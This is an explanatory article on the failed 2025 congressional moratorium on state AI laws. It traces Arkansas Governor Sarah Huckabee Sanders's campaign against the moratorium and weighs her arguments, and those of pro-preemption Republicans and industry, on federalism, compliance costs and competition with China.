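# Sarah Huckabee Sanders and the case for letting states regulate AI

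## What was the 2025 moratorium, and how did Sanders come to lead Republican governors against it?

Sarah Huckabee Sanders has been the Republican governor of Arkansas since January 2023. She was White House press secretary in Donald Trump's first term and calls herself a strong supporter of the president. In June 2025 she backed the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package that carried most of Trump's agenda, but asked Congress to remove one provision. That provision, usually called the moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years.

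This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it possible by ranking federal statutes above state ones. But as the lawyer Viet Dinh told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2007), the clause is only a rule for choosing between conflicting laws and does not itself give Congress authority to preempt. Congress must rely on another constitutional power, which for software sold across the country is usually its power over interstate commerce. A statute can preempt state law explicitly, as this one would have, but courts can also infer preemption. The Congressional Research Service divides inferred preemption into "field preemption", where federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that states have no room to regulate it, and "conflict preemption", where a state law conflicts with a federal one.

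When federal law displaces a state rule, it usually supplies a federal rule in its place. The moratorium supplied none. Nash (2010) named this arrangement in *Null Preemption*, using the case of the federal refusal to let states limit greenhouse gases from car exhausts while Washington set no limits either. Nash found the practice historically uncommon and the case for it narrow. Much of that criticism concerns agencies that introduce it by the "back door", so it applies only partly to the moratorium, which Congress itself would have voted for, but the gap in the law would have been much the same. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "regulatory vacuum". The vacuum would not have been complete, because existing federal law would still have applied to AI. In mid-May, Fortune (2025) reported, Trump was also about to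 sign a bipartisan bill with stricter penalties for distributing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

### The House text

The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The moratorium was in section 43201, just below a $500 million grant for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The text on the U.S. Congress website would have barred states, cities and counties, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce.

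The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, including laws already on the books. Legislatures could still have passed new laws, although some news reports described a ban on doing so, but those laws would have had no effect until the ten years ended. The moratorium also covered much more than chatbots. It defined an "automated decision system" as any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influenced or replaced a human decision. A good deal of ordinary software for lending, hiring or setting rents fits that definition.

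There were two exceptions, and the drafting of the first caused trouble. A law qualified only if it met three conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline permits and similar procedures so as to ease its adoption;
- it imposed no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposed that requirement, or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI;
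- any fee or bond it charged was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

The House text joined these conditions with "and", so a law had to meet both to be exempt. A state's ordinary ban on deceptive business practices, applied to a company that lies about its AI product, would meet the second condition because it treats all sellers alike. It would fail the first because it was not enacted to help AI along. Read literally, the text therefore did not exempt generally applicable laws, even though it named them. The text did not settle whether a law covering every business "regulates" AI in the first place. A state could have argued in court that it does not, and the court might have agreed.

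The second exception, which applied independently of the first, preserved any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. Tech Policy Press, which tracked the bill, lists it among the changes made between the committee's approval on 13 May and the House vote nine days later. The exception matters for Sanders' most prominent example, AI child pornography, because prosecutors could have continued to charge people under a state criminal law against AI-generated sexual images, although a civil claim under the same law might have failed.

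### The Senate's versions

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a budget bill. Under the Byrd Rule, a senator can object to anything in such a bill that is extraneous to the budget, and the Senate's parliamentarian advises on whether the objection holds. A flat ban on state AI laws was clearly open to such an objection, so on 5 June the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, released a substitute that tied the ban to funding. According to Roll Call (2025), the text offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in underserved places, but only to states that paused their AI regulations.

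Senators also disputed how much money a state stood to lose. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the first Cruz proposal threatened access to the whole $42 billion broadband fund and that a late-June revision limited the threat to the new $500 million. Cruz called that sum optional. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, did not believe him. The committee's Democrats argued in a brief that the Commerce Department could withdraw broadband money already committed to states and return it with the AI condition attached. On 27 June the parliamentarian allowed the provision as long as its conditions applied only to the $500 million.

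The revision, released on 25 June, also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and addressed the problem with the conjunction between the exceptions. Brody (2025), in *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues*, noted that Cruz's office had put "or" between them, which appeared to exempt generally applicable laws such as tax and criminal statutes. Laws aimed specifically at AI remained blocked for any state that took the money. Lawyers at the research institute LawAI read the text as a prohibition that private parties could enforce, so such a state could have faced lawsuits from companies seeking to stop its AI laws, as well as the loss of its grant.

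### The last week of June

Many Republicans had objected before Sanders did. Dozens of state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in mid-May. In early June, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the provision, and said she would have voted no. The Washington Examiner's *AI provision in 'big, beautiful bill' splits Republicans* reported that Senators Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rand Paul of Kentucky had told reporters they disliked it, though Paul doubted that anything would change. On 18 June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee joined Cantwell for a public roundtable with their states' attorneys general.

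Sanders entered the argument on Thursday 26 June with a post on X and a Washington Post essay, *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*. In the essay, she asked all senators to join Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri, whom she described as already "staunchly opposed"; Hawley had promised to force a floor vote. *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill* (Adams, 2025) reports that she also credited both senators for their opposition in comments to a conservative news site that day. Also on 26 June, associations representing states, cities and counties sent congressional leaders their own letter, which NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published.

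On Friday 27 June, seventeen Republican governors (2025) sent a letter asking Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson to strip the provision before the bill reached Trump's desk. Besides Sanders, six signers governed Southern states (Tennessee, Georgia, Alabama, South Carolina, Louisiana and Oklahoma), five came from the Midwest (Missouri, Iowa, Nebraska and the two Dakotas) and five from the West (Utah, Wyoming, Montana, Idaho and Alaska). They made up 63 percent of the 27 Republican governors at the time. The governors of Texas and Florida, the two largest Republican-led states, were among those who didn't sign, though that doesn't show they supported the moratorium. The letter still had some political weight because Thune is from South Dakota and Johnson is from Louisiana, so each leader received the request from his own governor.

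Sanders's office seems to have drafted the governors' letter or supplied most of it, because its overlap with her essay of the day before is hard to explain otherwise. Whole sentences match, Arkansas is the first example in both, and both close on states as "laboratories of democracy", the idea that one state can try a policy at its own risk while others watch the results. The Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress* singled her out, as did the first news report, Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*. The Republican Governors Association presented the letter as a joint one and did not single her out.

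Both documents also describe a straightforward ten-year ban, which had been the House version. By the time she wrote, the Senate was working on the funding condition.

### The compromise and the vote

Two days after the letter, on Sunday 29 June, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and listed several kinds of state law as exempt, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last exemption mattered in Nashville because Tennessee's ELVIS Act restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice.

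A qualifying phrase undid much of this, because the listed laws were exempt only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), published that same evening, argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, since it aims almost entirely at AI and AI companies would bear nearly all of its cost. The argument depended partly on a comma, which Arnold and Bullock thought made the test apply to the whole list and not just to its last item, the common law. They also noted that the deal subjected general laws, such as those on data protection, to a burden test they had not faced before. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which supported the deal, interpreted the clause as a few examples of general laws that would be exempt.

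Arnold and Bullock's reading fits the text better, at least for laws written with AI in mind. An exemption is weak if a company can contest it in court by claiming that the law burdens it. Cantwell's office went further in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, listing dozens of state measures it thought at risk. One was an Arkansas law that has banned automated dialing with recorded messages for telemarketing since 1981. Cantwell argued that such laws treat machines differently from human callers and so are not "generally applicable". Parts of the list look overstated. It includes criminal laws on intimate images, yet its section on election deepfakes covers only laws without criminal penalties, which suggests that criminal laws would be safe.

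The deal lasted about a day before Blackburn withdrew on Monday 30 June, saying in a statement to Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She said Congress could not block the states from acting until it passed national laws on children's safety and privacy. That night she joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strike the whole provision, with Susan Collins of Maine as another sponsor. The amendment needed four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it.

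Shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the larger bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the bill as a whole, cast the only vote against removing it. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, though some reports name him as the lone holdout. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

### How much of this was her doing

In her press release, Sanders called the vote "a monumental win for state leaders", for Trump's bill and for the American people. "State leaders" could include the Democrats and state legislators who had also fought the provision, but her post on X, quoted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), described the winners as "Republican Governors". She thanked Blackburn in both statements. Calling the vote a win for Trump's bill was a little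 awkward, since Cruz said that Trump had called the abandoned compromise "a terrific agreement".

The Arkansas Governor's Office titled its release *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*. The removal did follow her calls, but the hint that they caused it is overstated. Blackburn made her Sunday deal with Cruz after the essay and the letter, which Tennessee's own governor, Bill Lee, had signed. That deal is difficult to explain if the governors' appeal was decisive. The new factors between Sunday and Monday were the burden clause and the reaction to it from lawyers, Cantwell, and a coalition of more than 130 organizations. Parents whose children had died after online harms had also been writing to senators. Cruz blamed China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, among others, but not Republican governors, though he had an obvious reason not to quarrel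 with them in public.

The number of other opponents also suggests that Sanders did not play a large role in the moratorium's defeat. Hawley, Blackburn, Johnson and Paul had all expressed objections by the time she published, and four Republican senators were enough to block it. MeriTalk reported that more than 260 state lawmakers had signed a letter against it, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counted 40 attorneys general among its opponents. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later attributed the failure to bad drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit the moratorium into a reconciliation bill, which would mean that every campaigner deserves less credit.

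Sanders gave Republican senators political cover. Critics could accuse a senator who voted to strike the provision of siding with Democrats against the president's bill, but that charge was harder to press when Trump's former press secretary and most Republican governors wanted the same thing. Of the Senate's 53 Republicans, 32 represented states whose governors had signed the letter. According to Axios (2025), Republican opponents worried about losing worthwhile laws in their own states, which was the letter's main point, and about the risk to internet grants, which the letter did not mention. Her intervention may well have helped turn a narrow defeat for Cruz into a rout, but there is much less reason to think it caused the defeat.

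## What did she argue, and does each argument hold?

Sanders made her case in two short documents, the essay and the letter she signed with sixteen other governors. Some of her claims, including the most alarming one, appear only in the essay.

### Protecting children and consumers

Sanders wrote that if the moratorium passed, Arkansas and other states would be "unable to ban AI child pornography for a full decade". The letter from the Republican Governors (2025) makes the milder claim that Arkansas's protections could not take effect for ten years. Both documents describe the state's laws without naming them. After the Senate vote, the Arkansas Governor's Office identified them as Acts 977, 159 and 927 of 2025. The moratorium's exceptions apply differently to each, because Act 977 is a criminal law, Act 159 gives people a right to sue, and Act 927 settles who owns AI output.

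Act 977 began as the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025). Arkansas already made it a crime to possess, view or distribute sexual material depicting a child. The act extends those crimes to images, including AI-generated ones, that are "indistinguishable" from a real child, meaning that an ordinary viewer would think they show an actual child. It doesn't cover drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings. It also exempts police investigations, online services that host other people's content, and images that such a service generates in good-faith safety testing. Possession and distribution keep their existing felony penalties. A related offense, which the act renames "electronic facilitation of child sexual abuse", is a Class B felony, punishable by five to twenty years in prison.

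Sanders wrote that the state had banned sexually explicit AI images of "real people", but Act 977 covers only images of children and does not require that the child exist. She may also have been thinking of other statutes, since MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Arkansas* mentions several Arkansas laws from 2025 on sexual deepfakes.

Act 977 would almost certainly have survived the House version of the moratorium, because the exception for criminal penalties covers every offense in the act. A House committee spokesperson told IAPP that the late changes to the text were important for enforcement against child sexual abuse material. House Republicans had therefore addressed Sanders's main example five weeks before she published it.

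Her claim fits the Senate's drafts better. The 5 June text, in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), had no exemption for criminal laws. The Center for American Progress warned in *4 Reasons the Senate’s AI Pause Should Be Opposed* (2025) that the Senate's version would halt prosecutions under state laws on child sexual abuse material that specifically mention AI. Cruz's side disagreed. The Senate Commerce Committee said in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that "tech-neutral" state laws on such material would be unaffected.

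Act 977 falls between those two descriptions. It mentions AI, but it bans an indistinguishable image however someone makes it, and the older Arkansas statute already listed computer-generated images. A court would probably have called Act 977 generally applicable, though a prosecutor could not have been sure in advance.

It is also unclear whether the Senate's ban would have bound Arkansas. *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, describes the 5 June draft as a standalone ban much like the House's. The revision of 25 June, a day before Sanders's essay, applied only to states that received the federal money. Sanders thus described a ban that was unconditional, like the House's, and lacked a criminal exemption, like the Senate's. When she published, neither chamber's text had both features. If critics were right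 that the condition put the whole broadband fund at risk, though, Arkansas could not easily have refused it.

Federal law would also have continued to apply. Since 2003 it has covered computer-generated images indistinguishable from images of a real child, although a defendant can escape some charges by showing that no actual child was involved. A separate federal statute covers obscene images. State law fills gaps in federal law, but such images would not have been legal during a decade without state bans.

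Act 159, originally the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1071* (2025), was more exposed. It amends a 2016 law that gives people control over the commercial use of their identity. It adds AI-generated images to the definitions of "photograph" and "likeness", and AI simulations to a new definition of "voice". Sanders left out the word "commercial" when she described the act. The act creates no crime, and Akin's *Arkansas Protects Individuals Whose Voice or Likeness Are Replicated Through AI* (2025) describes civil remedies such as injunctions and damages. Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, doesn't protect them against intellectual property claims. The act declares that the rights it covers are not intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230, which helps platforms keep their immunity.

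Because Act 159 carries no criminal penalty, it would have had to qualify under the House text's other exception. Read literally, that exception would not cover the Act, whose purpose is to restrict certain uses of AI, not to facilitate them. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, rated Tennessee's similar ELVIS Act as "possibly" voided, and thought the outcome might depend on whether a court considered only the new AI wording or the whole statute it amended. Arkansas would have had a fairly good argument, since its 2016 law already covered reproductions of a person's image by "any means other than a photograph". Someone whose face appeared in an AI-made advertisement could probably have sued under that wording, though someone whose voice was simulated would have had a harder case.

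Act 927, which began as the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1876* (2025), gives ownership of AI-generated content to the person who supplied the prompt. It gives ownership of a trained model to the person who supplied the training data, if the data was lawfully acquired and no contract transfers the rights. When employees do this work at their employer's direction, the employer owns the result. The act forbids nothing and sets no penalty. It would probably have survived the moratorium, because clear ownership arguably makes AI easier to adopt and the act imposes no requirement on any AI system.

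Existing federal law is a bigger problem for Act 927 than the moratorium was. Sanders called the act "basic copyright guidelines", but copyright is mainly a federal matter, and the Copyright Act already overrides state rights equivalent to copyright. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not make a user the author of what an AI system produces. Arkansas may therefore have granted ownership of material that has no copyright under federal law, and a court could decline to enforce the grant.

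The moratorium was a greater threat to some other states' laws. Haykel judged that it would "likely" void an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and Utah's 2024 AI law, which requires businesses to tell customers in some circumstances that they are dealing with AI. Sanders mentioned both states only in passing. The governors' letter dropped Illinois and Tennessee but kept Utah and described its disclosure rule. That rule is a much less alarming example than child pornography, but it better supports the case against the moratorium.

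All the dangers Sanders named come from people misusing AI, from "bad actors in the AI industry", or from disruption to jobs and ways of life. She did not discuss catastrophic accidents, AI-assisted weapons or the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. Haykel noted that the moratorium would also have blocked bills aimed at the most powerful models, such as New York's proposed RAISE Act, but neither the essay nor the letter mentions those bills.

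### Distrust of Congress

Sanders predicted that if Congress blocked state laws, it would be "paralyzed by industry lobbying and fail to act" on replacing them. As evidence, she cited its "glacial movement" on protecting children from social media.

The history of the Kids Online Safety Act supports her argument. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2022. It would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design does not contribute to harms such as eating disorders and suicidal behavior among minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it in May 2025. A later draft bill from Blackburn's office still would create a Kids Online Safety Council.

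Industry lobbying was one reason for the delay. Meta and the trade association NetChoice opposed the bill, although Microsoft and Snap supported it. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability, and Speaker Johnson also had free-speech concerns. Sanders's description of the delay is fair, but her explanation for the failure is therefore incomplete.

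She did not mention the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump had signed on 19 May 2025, just over five weeks before her essay. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz was the lead sponsor in the Senate. Congress passed the act in less than a year, with only two votes against it in the House.

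The two bills suggest that Congress can act quickly against a narrow and widely condemned abuse, particularly when large technology companies support the bill, as Meta and Google did. Congress has had much more trouble making companies change how their products work, and Sanders's prediction is plausible for rules of that kind. But she made the prediction about AI child pornography, where Congress was most likely to act and had already done so in part. Her argument is better supported for AI more broadly. According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, Congress had yet to take up a comprehensive AI bill beyond regulating sexually explicit deepfakes.

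Sanders did not mention another reason to doubt that federal rules would have followed. Companies that dislike differing state laws have a motive to ask Congress for a national standard. The moratorium would have removed most of that motive for ten years by freeing them from the state laws without imposing federal ones.

The governors' letter omits the charge about lobbying, perhaps because it was addressed to the leaders of Congress. Instead, the governors complain that Congress was "burying" the provision "without a thoughtful public debate". This complaint is easier to prove, given Marjorie Taylor Greene's admission about her own vote. It is also easier to satisfy, since Congress could consider preemption in a separate bill with its own hearings and vote. Doing so would not address the essay's complaint about lobbying.

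### Federalism and the founders

Sanders wrote that stripping every state of the right to regulate AI is "the antithesis of what our founders envisioned". She cited no clause of the Constitution, threatened no lawsuit and did not predict that a court would strike the moratorium down, so she does not seem to have been arguing that it was unconstitutional.

Others did raise that possibility. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) quotes the law firm DLA Piper on a possible challenge under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The best precedent for one is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and businesses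 but may not issue orders to state legislatures. The moratorium was open to a similar objection because it restricted what states could enforce and set no rule for companies.

In the same decision, the Court explained that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 can forbid states to regulate fares and routes because its real effect is to give airlines a right to operate free of such state rules. Congress could have defended the moratorium as giving AI developers a similar right under its power over interstate commerce, and that defense would probably have succeeded for most commercial AI. The Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of federal funding, so the dispute there would have been over whether states would lose so much money by refusing that the condition amounted to coercion.

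The political claim about the founders is harder to settle, because they left evidence for both sides. In Federalist No. 45, James Madison wrote that the states would keep broad powers over "the lives, liberties, and properties of the people", which fits Sanders's view of consumer and child protection. But the delegates met in 1787 partly because states were obstructing one another's trade, and they gave Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce to deal with it. Madison even wanted Congress to be able to veto state laws, though the Convention rejected this. A ten-year ban with no federal rules in its place is hard to reconcile with Federalist No. 45, but "antithesis" is too strong a word for Congress limiting state regulation of a national market.

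The letter applies the same phrase about the founders to a provision buried in a larger bill without debate, so the other governors signed a somewhat narrower objection than the one Sanders made alone.

Sanders did not reject federal regulation as such in either document. In her essay, she described Arkansas's AI protections as "changes that every state and Congress should get behind" and urged Congress to adopt the state's limits on Chinese-owned property nationally. She opposed removing state protections before any federal ones existed. She did not discuss whether a federal AI law should be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Someone could agree with nearly everything in her essay and still accept a ceiling if Congress wrote adequate protections first.

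### Laboratories of democracy

Sanders ended by asking Congress to let states remain "the laboratories of democracy they were intended to be". The idea comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, and could refuse one if existing suppliers already met demand. The Supreme Court struck the law down as an unreasonable limit on an ordinary business. Brandeis objected that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory", trying new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

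Brandeis was criticizing judges who blocked state laws, not arguing that Congress lacked the power to displace them. He also called state experiments one of the "happy incidents" of the federal system, which suggests a welcome result but not necessarily the purpose that Sanders's "intended to be" implies. The Oklahoma law was not an obvious model for AI policy either. It protected existing ice companies from new competitors, and opponents of state AI laws make much the same complaint about rules that only large developers can afford to follow. The dispute over a patchwork of state laws is partly about whether a state can regulate AI without affecting the rest of the country. Still, some Republicans who are generally suspicious of regulation supported the argument. Reason reported that Rand Paul opposed the moratorium partly because it would compromise state-level experimentation.

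The case for states as laboratories also depends on results, and there were few in June 2025. Orrick's *What Happened to the Big Beautiful Bill’s AI Regulation Enforcement Pause?* (2025) named the Colorado AI Act, the California AI Transparency Act and the new Texas Responsible AI Governance Act among the laws that the moratorium could have affected, but none of the three had taken effect. Utah's law had been in force for only about a year, but it is a modest example of what Sanders had in mind, because the legislature narrowed its disclosure rules in 2025 after the first version had been in use.

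New York City had produced some of the clearest evidence, and it was discouraging. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many employers may have decided that the law did not cover their software, so the researchers could not tell how many were breaking it. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors found the city's enforcement ineffective. This counts in favor of experimenting because other governments can now avoid a rule that lets companies decide for themselves whether it applies, but it does not show that the law protected job applicants.

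States have also copied or avoided one another's laws before there were any results. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's in March 2025, Texas legislators cut back their own bill before passing it, and Colorado postponed its law that August. These states were responding more to predicted costs and lobbying than to measured effects. The Texas act and the Illinois hiring law took effect in January 2026, so there is less than a year of enforcement to examine. The record supports letting the experiments continue, but it does not yet support Sanders's stronger claim that states had already found "smart regulations" that protect consumers while encouraging the industry.

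In 2023 Sanders signed Arkansas's Social Media Safety Act, which required platforms to verify the ages of new users and get a parent's consent before giving a minor an account. NetChoice sued in *NetChoice v. Griffin*, and Judge Timothy Brooks temporarily blocked the law the day before it was due to take effect. He blocked it permanently on 31 March 2025, less than three months before Sanders's essay. Brooks held that the law violated the First Amendment by restricting access to lawful speech more than its purpose justified, and that it was too vague about which companies it covered.

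The legislature tried again within weeks. According to Mitchell Williams, an Arkansas law firm, Act 900 of 2025 widened the definition of a social media platform, banned practices that evoke addiction or compulsive use in children under 16, and restricted notifications to them at certain times. NetChoice challenged that law too. The moratorium might also have threatened it, since Hogan Lovells warned in *US House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement* that the House text could reach laws on online safety, age verification and algorithms. Act 900 would have been a better example for Sanders than Act 977, though citing it would have drawn attention to a state policy whose earlier version a federal court had just rejected.

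The First Amendment could also limit Act 977. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography because it covered images that were not obscene and involved no real child. Act 977 uses the narrower word "indistinguishable", but it does not require prosecutors to prove that an image is obscene or involved a real child. So a defendant could challenge part of the act even though Congress left the state free to enforce it.

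## How does her position differ from that of pro-preemption Republicans and the AI industry?

Supporters of preemption objected to what fifty legislatures could do to companies that sell one product nationwide, but rarely to the laws that Sanders described. She answered their argument that state regulation helps China, but not their arguments that complying with many different laws costs too much and that California's rules spread to states that never voted for them.

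### The cost of complying with fifty sets of rules

A company that sells an AI product in every state has to learn each state's requirements and sometimes change the product or keep extra records. Much of the cost doesn't depend on how many customers the company has, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. The American Innovators Network, a lobby for startups, said in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2025 that complying with a patchwork of state laws "on a paper-thin budget" had become "a complete barrier to entry for startups".

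Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted over a thousand AI bills in states and cities in less than half a year. In December, Nathan Leamer of the advocacy group Build American AI told Semafor there were about 1,200 state "proposals and laws". Leamer's group is affiliated with Leading the Future, a political fund that started with $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

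House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana linked the patchwork of state laws to investment. He spoke of companies investing $10 billion or $20 billion at a time and said he wanted that money spent in America, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, warned of "50 different AI models for 50 different states", in remarks that Webull republished. Trump said that AI companies needed "one source of approval or disapproval", Fitzgerald reported in *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them*. Trump's phrase describes most state AI laws poorly, because they require disclosures or prohibit particular uses but do not make a company get permission before releasing a product.

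Sanders said almost nothing about compliance costs in her essay or in the governors' letter, beyond the general claim that state rules encourage the industry's growth. Other opponents of preemption did address those costs. The Center for American Progress pointed out that most of the thousands of bills legislatures introduce every session never become law, so the number of proposals is a bad measure of the burden. Six Democratic attorneys general, whose letter appears in Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025), called concern about the burden overstated because states build on one another's laws.

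Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argued that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with local regulation, and that AI companies already comply with stricter European rules. Those industries are not good examples, because federal safety standards override differing state standards in much of them. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, even cited food and drug safety as a precedent for preemption. The European comparison shows only that large companies can manage, but the complaint is mainly that small ones can't.

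Still, the burden on startups is smaller than the bill counts suggest. Fitzgerald reported that 38 states adopted AI measures in 2025, but that total includes narrow laws that most startups can ignore, such as South Dakota's restriction on election deepfakes. The burden is probably real for a small firm that sells hiring or lending software, but slight for many others. Congress has usually wanted more than this before preempting state laws. After reviewing past cases, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that differences between state laws are not typically enough to justify preemption.

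### California's influence on other states

If California regulates how developers train or test models, they will probably follow its rules everywhere, because building a second model for the other 49 states would be expensive. People in Arkansas would then live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. The Consumer Choice Center's *Blackburn-Cruz 'AI Moratorium' compromise is a win for tech consumers* calls this the "California Spillover Effect".

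In *Who regulates AI*, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) accepted that states can govern how people use AI, for example in schools and hospitals. It objected to states regulating how companies build the models, since such a rule in one state changes the product for the whole country.

Sacks aimed the argument at Republican-led states. In a December 2025 post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), he wrote that their attempts to protect conservatives from biased AI would have "limited effectiveness" while California had the most market power. He objected in particular to laws against algorithmic discrimination in California, Colorado and Illinois, and said such "ideological meddling" had led to Google's image of a black George Washington. The example doesn't work, because Google's Gemini model produced such images in February 2024, before Colorado or Illinois had passed its law. His point about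 market power doesn't depend on the example.

The complaint about spillover is also hard to reconcile with the one about compliance costs, because a company that applies California's rule everywhere follows one rule instead of fifty. Both complaints can still be correct about different laws, since hiring rules may vary from state to state while California effectively sets the rules for advanced models.

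Sanders did not address spillover, although it is the hardest of these arguments for her to answer. Her appeal to laboratories of democracy depends on a state being able to keep an experiment within its borders. She could have replied that Arkansas's laws mostly concern what people do with AI, which a16z would leave to the states. But she defended the right of "any state to regulate AI", which includes California's right to regulate developers.

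Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, offered a reply that Sanders did not. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he argued that independent legislatures come up with ideas that a single regulator would miss. He wanted Congress to set minimum rules for national security and for harms that cross borders, and to let states go further. His argument accepts some spillover in exchange for better ideas, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks California's ideas are bad.

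Beyond their policy arguments, some supporters of preemption claimed that states never had the authority to regulate AI. Sacks wrote that the framers meant to "reserve" such interstate commerce for the federal government. According to *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025), Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, also believed that regulating AI was outside the states' jurisdiction. The Supreme Court has not gone that far. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. Even a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, which warns states against overreaching, accepts that they may set their own standards for people and businesses within their borders. The effects of state laws beyond state borders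 give Congress a reason to act, but states can regulate in the meantime.

### Competition with China

In remarks from two 2025 conferences, collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz said that if China wins the AI race, AI will be "a tool for global surveillance and control". He compared the choice to the 1990s, when President Clinton regulated the internet lightly and Europe made companies seek approval first. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, which he credited to technology and shale energy. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, tied the race to preemption in The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025), saying a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down".

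The European comparison supports light regulation more than it supports preemption. The gap Cruz cited is far smaller after adjusting for prices, because much of it comes from exchange rates. Regulation may have held Europe back to some extent, but many of the rules applied across the European Union, so a strict national law in the United States could do the same damage as strict state laws.

Like Cruz, Sanders wants America to beat China "on AI and everything else", as she wrote in a June 2025 post on X quoted by AlterNet. In her essay, she cited as proof that Arkansas was the first state to force a Chinese-affiliated company off its farmland, and that in 2025 it banned Chinese-owned companies from owning property around military bases and critical infrastructure. The farmland case dates from 2023, when the state ordered Syngenta, a seed and pesticide maker with a Chinese state-owned parent,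 to sell 160 acres.

The land bans protect her from the charge of being soft on China, but they don't show whether state AI laws slow American developers down. She answered that the country "cannot sacrifice the health, safety and prosperity of our own people" to compete, which could mean that protection is worth some loss of speed. But she then denied any conflict, saying that states had curbed AI's "worst excesses" while encouraging its growth, though she gave no figures for that growth.

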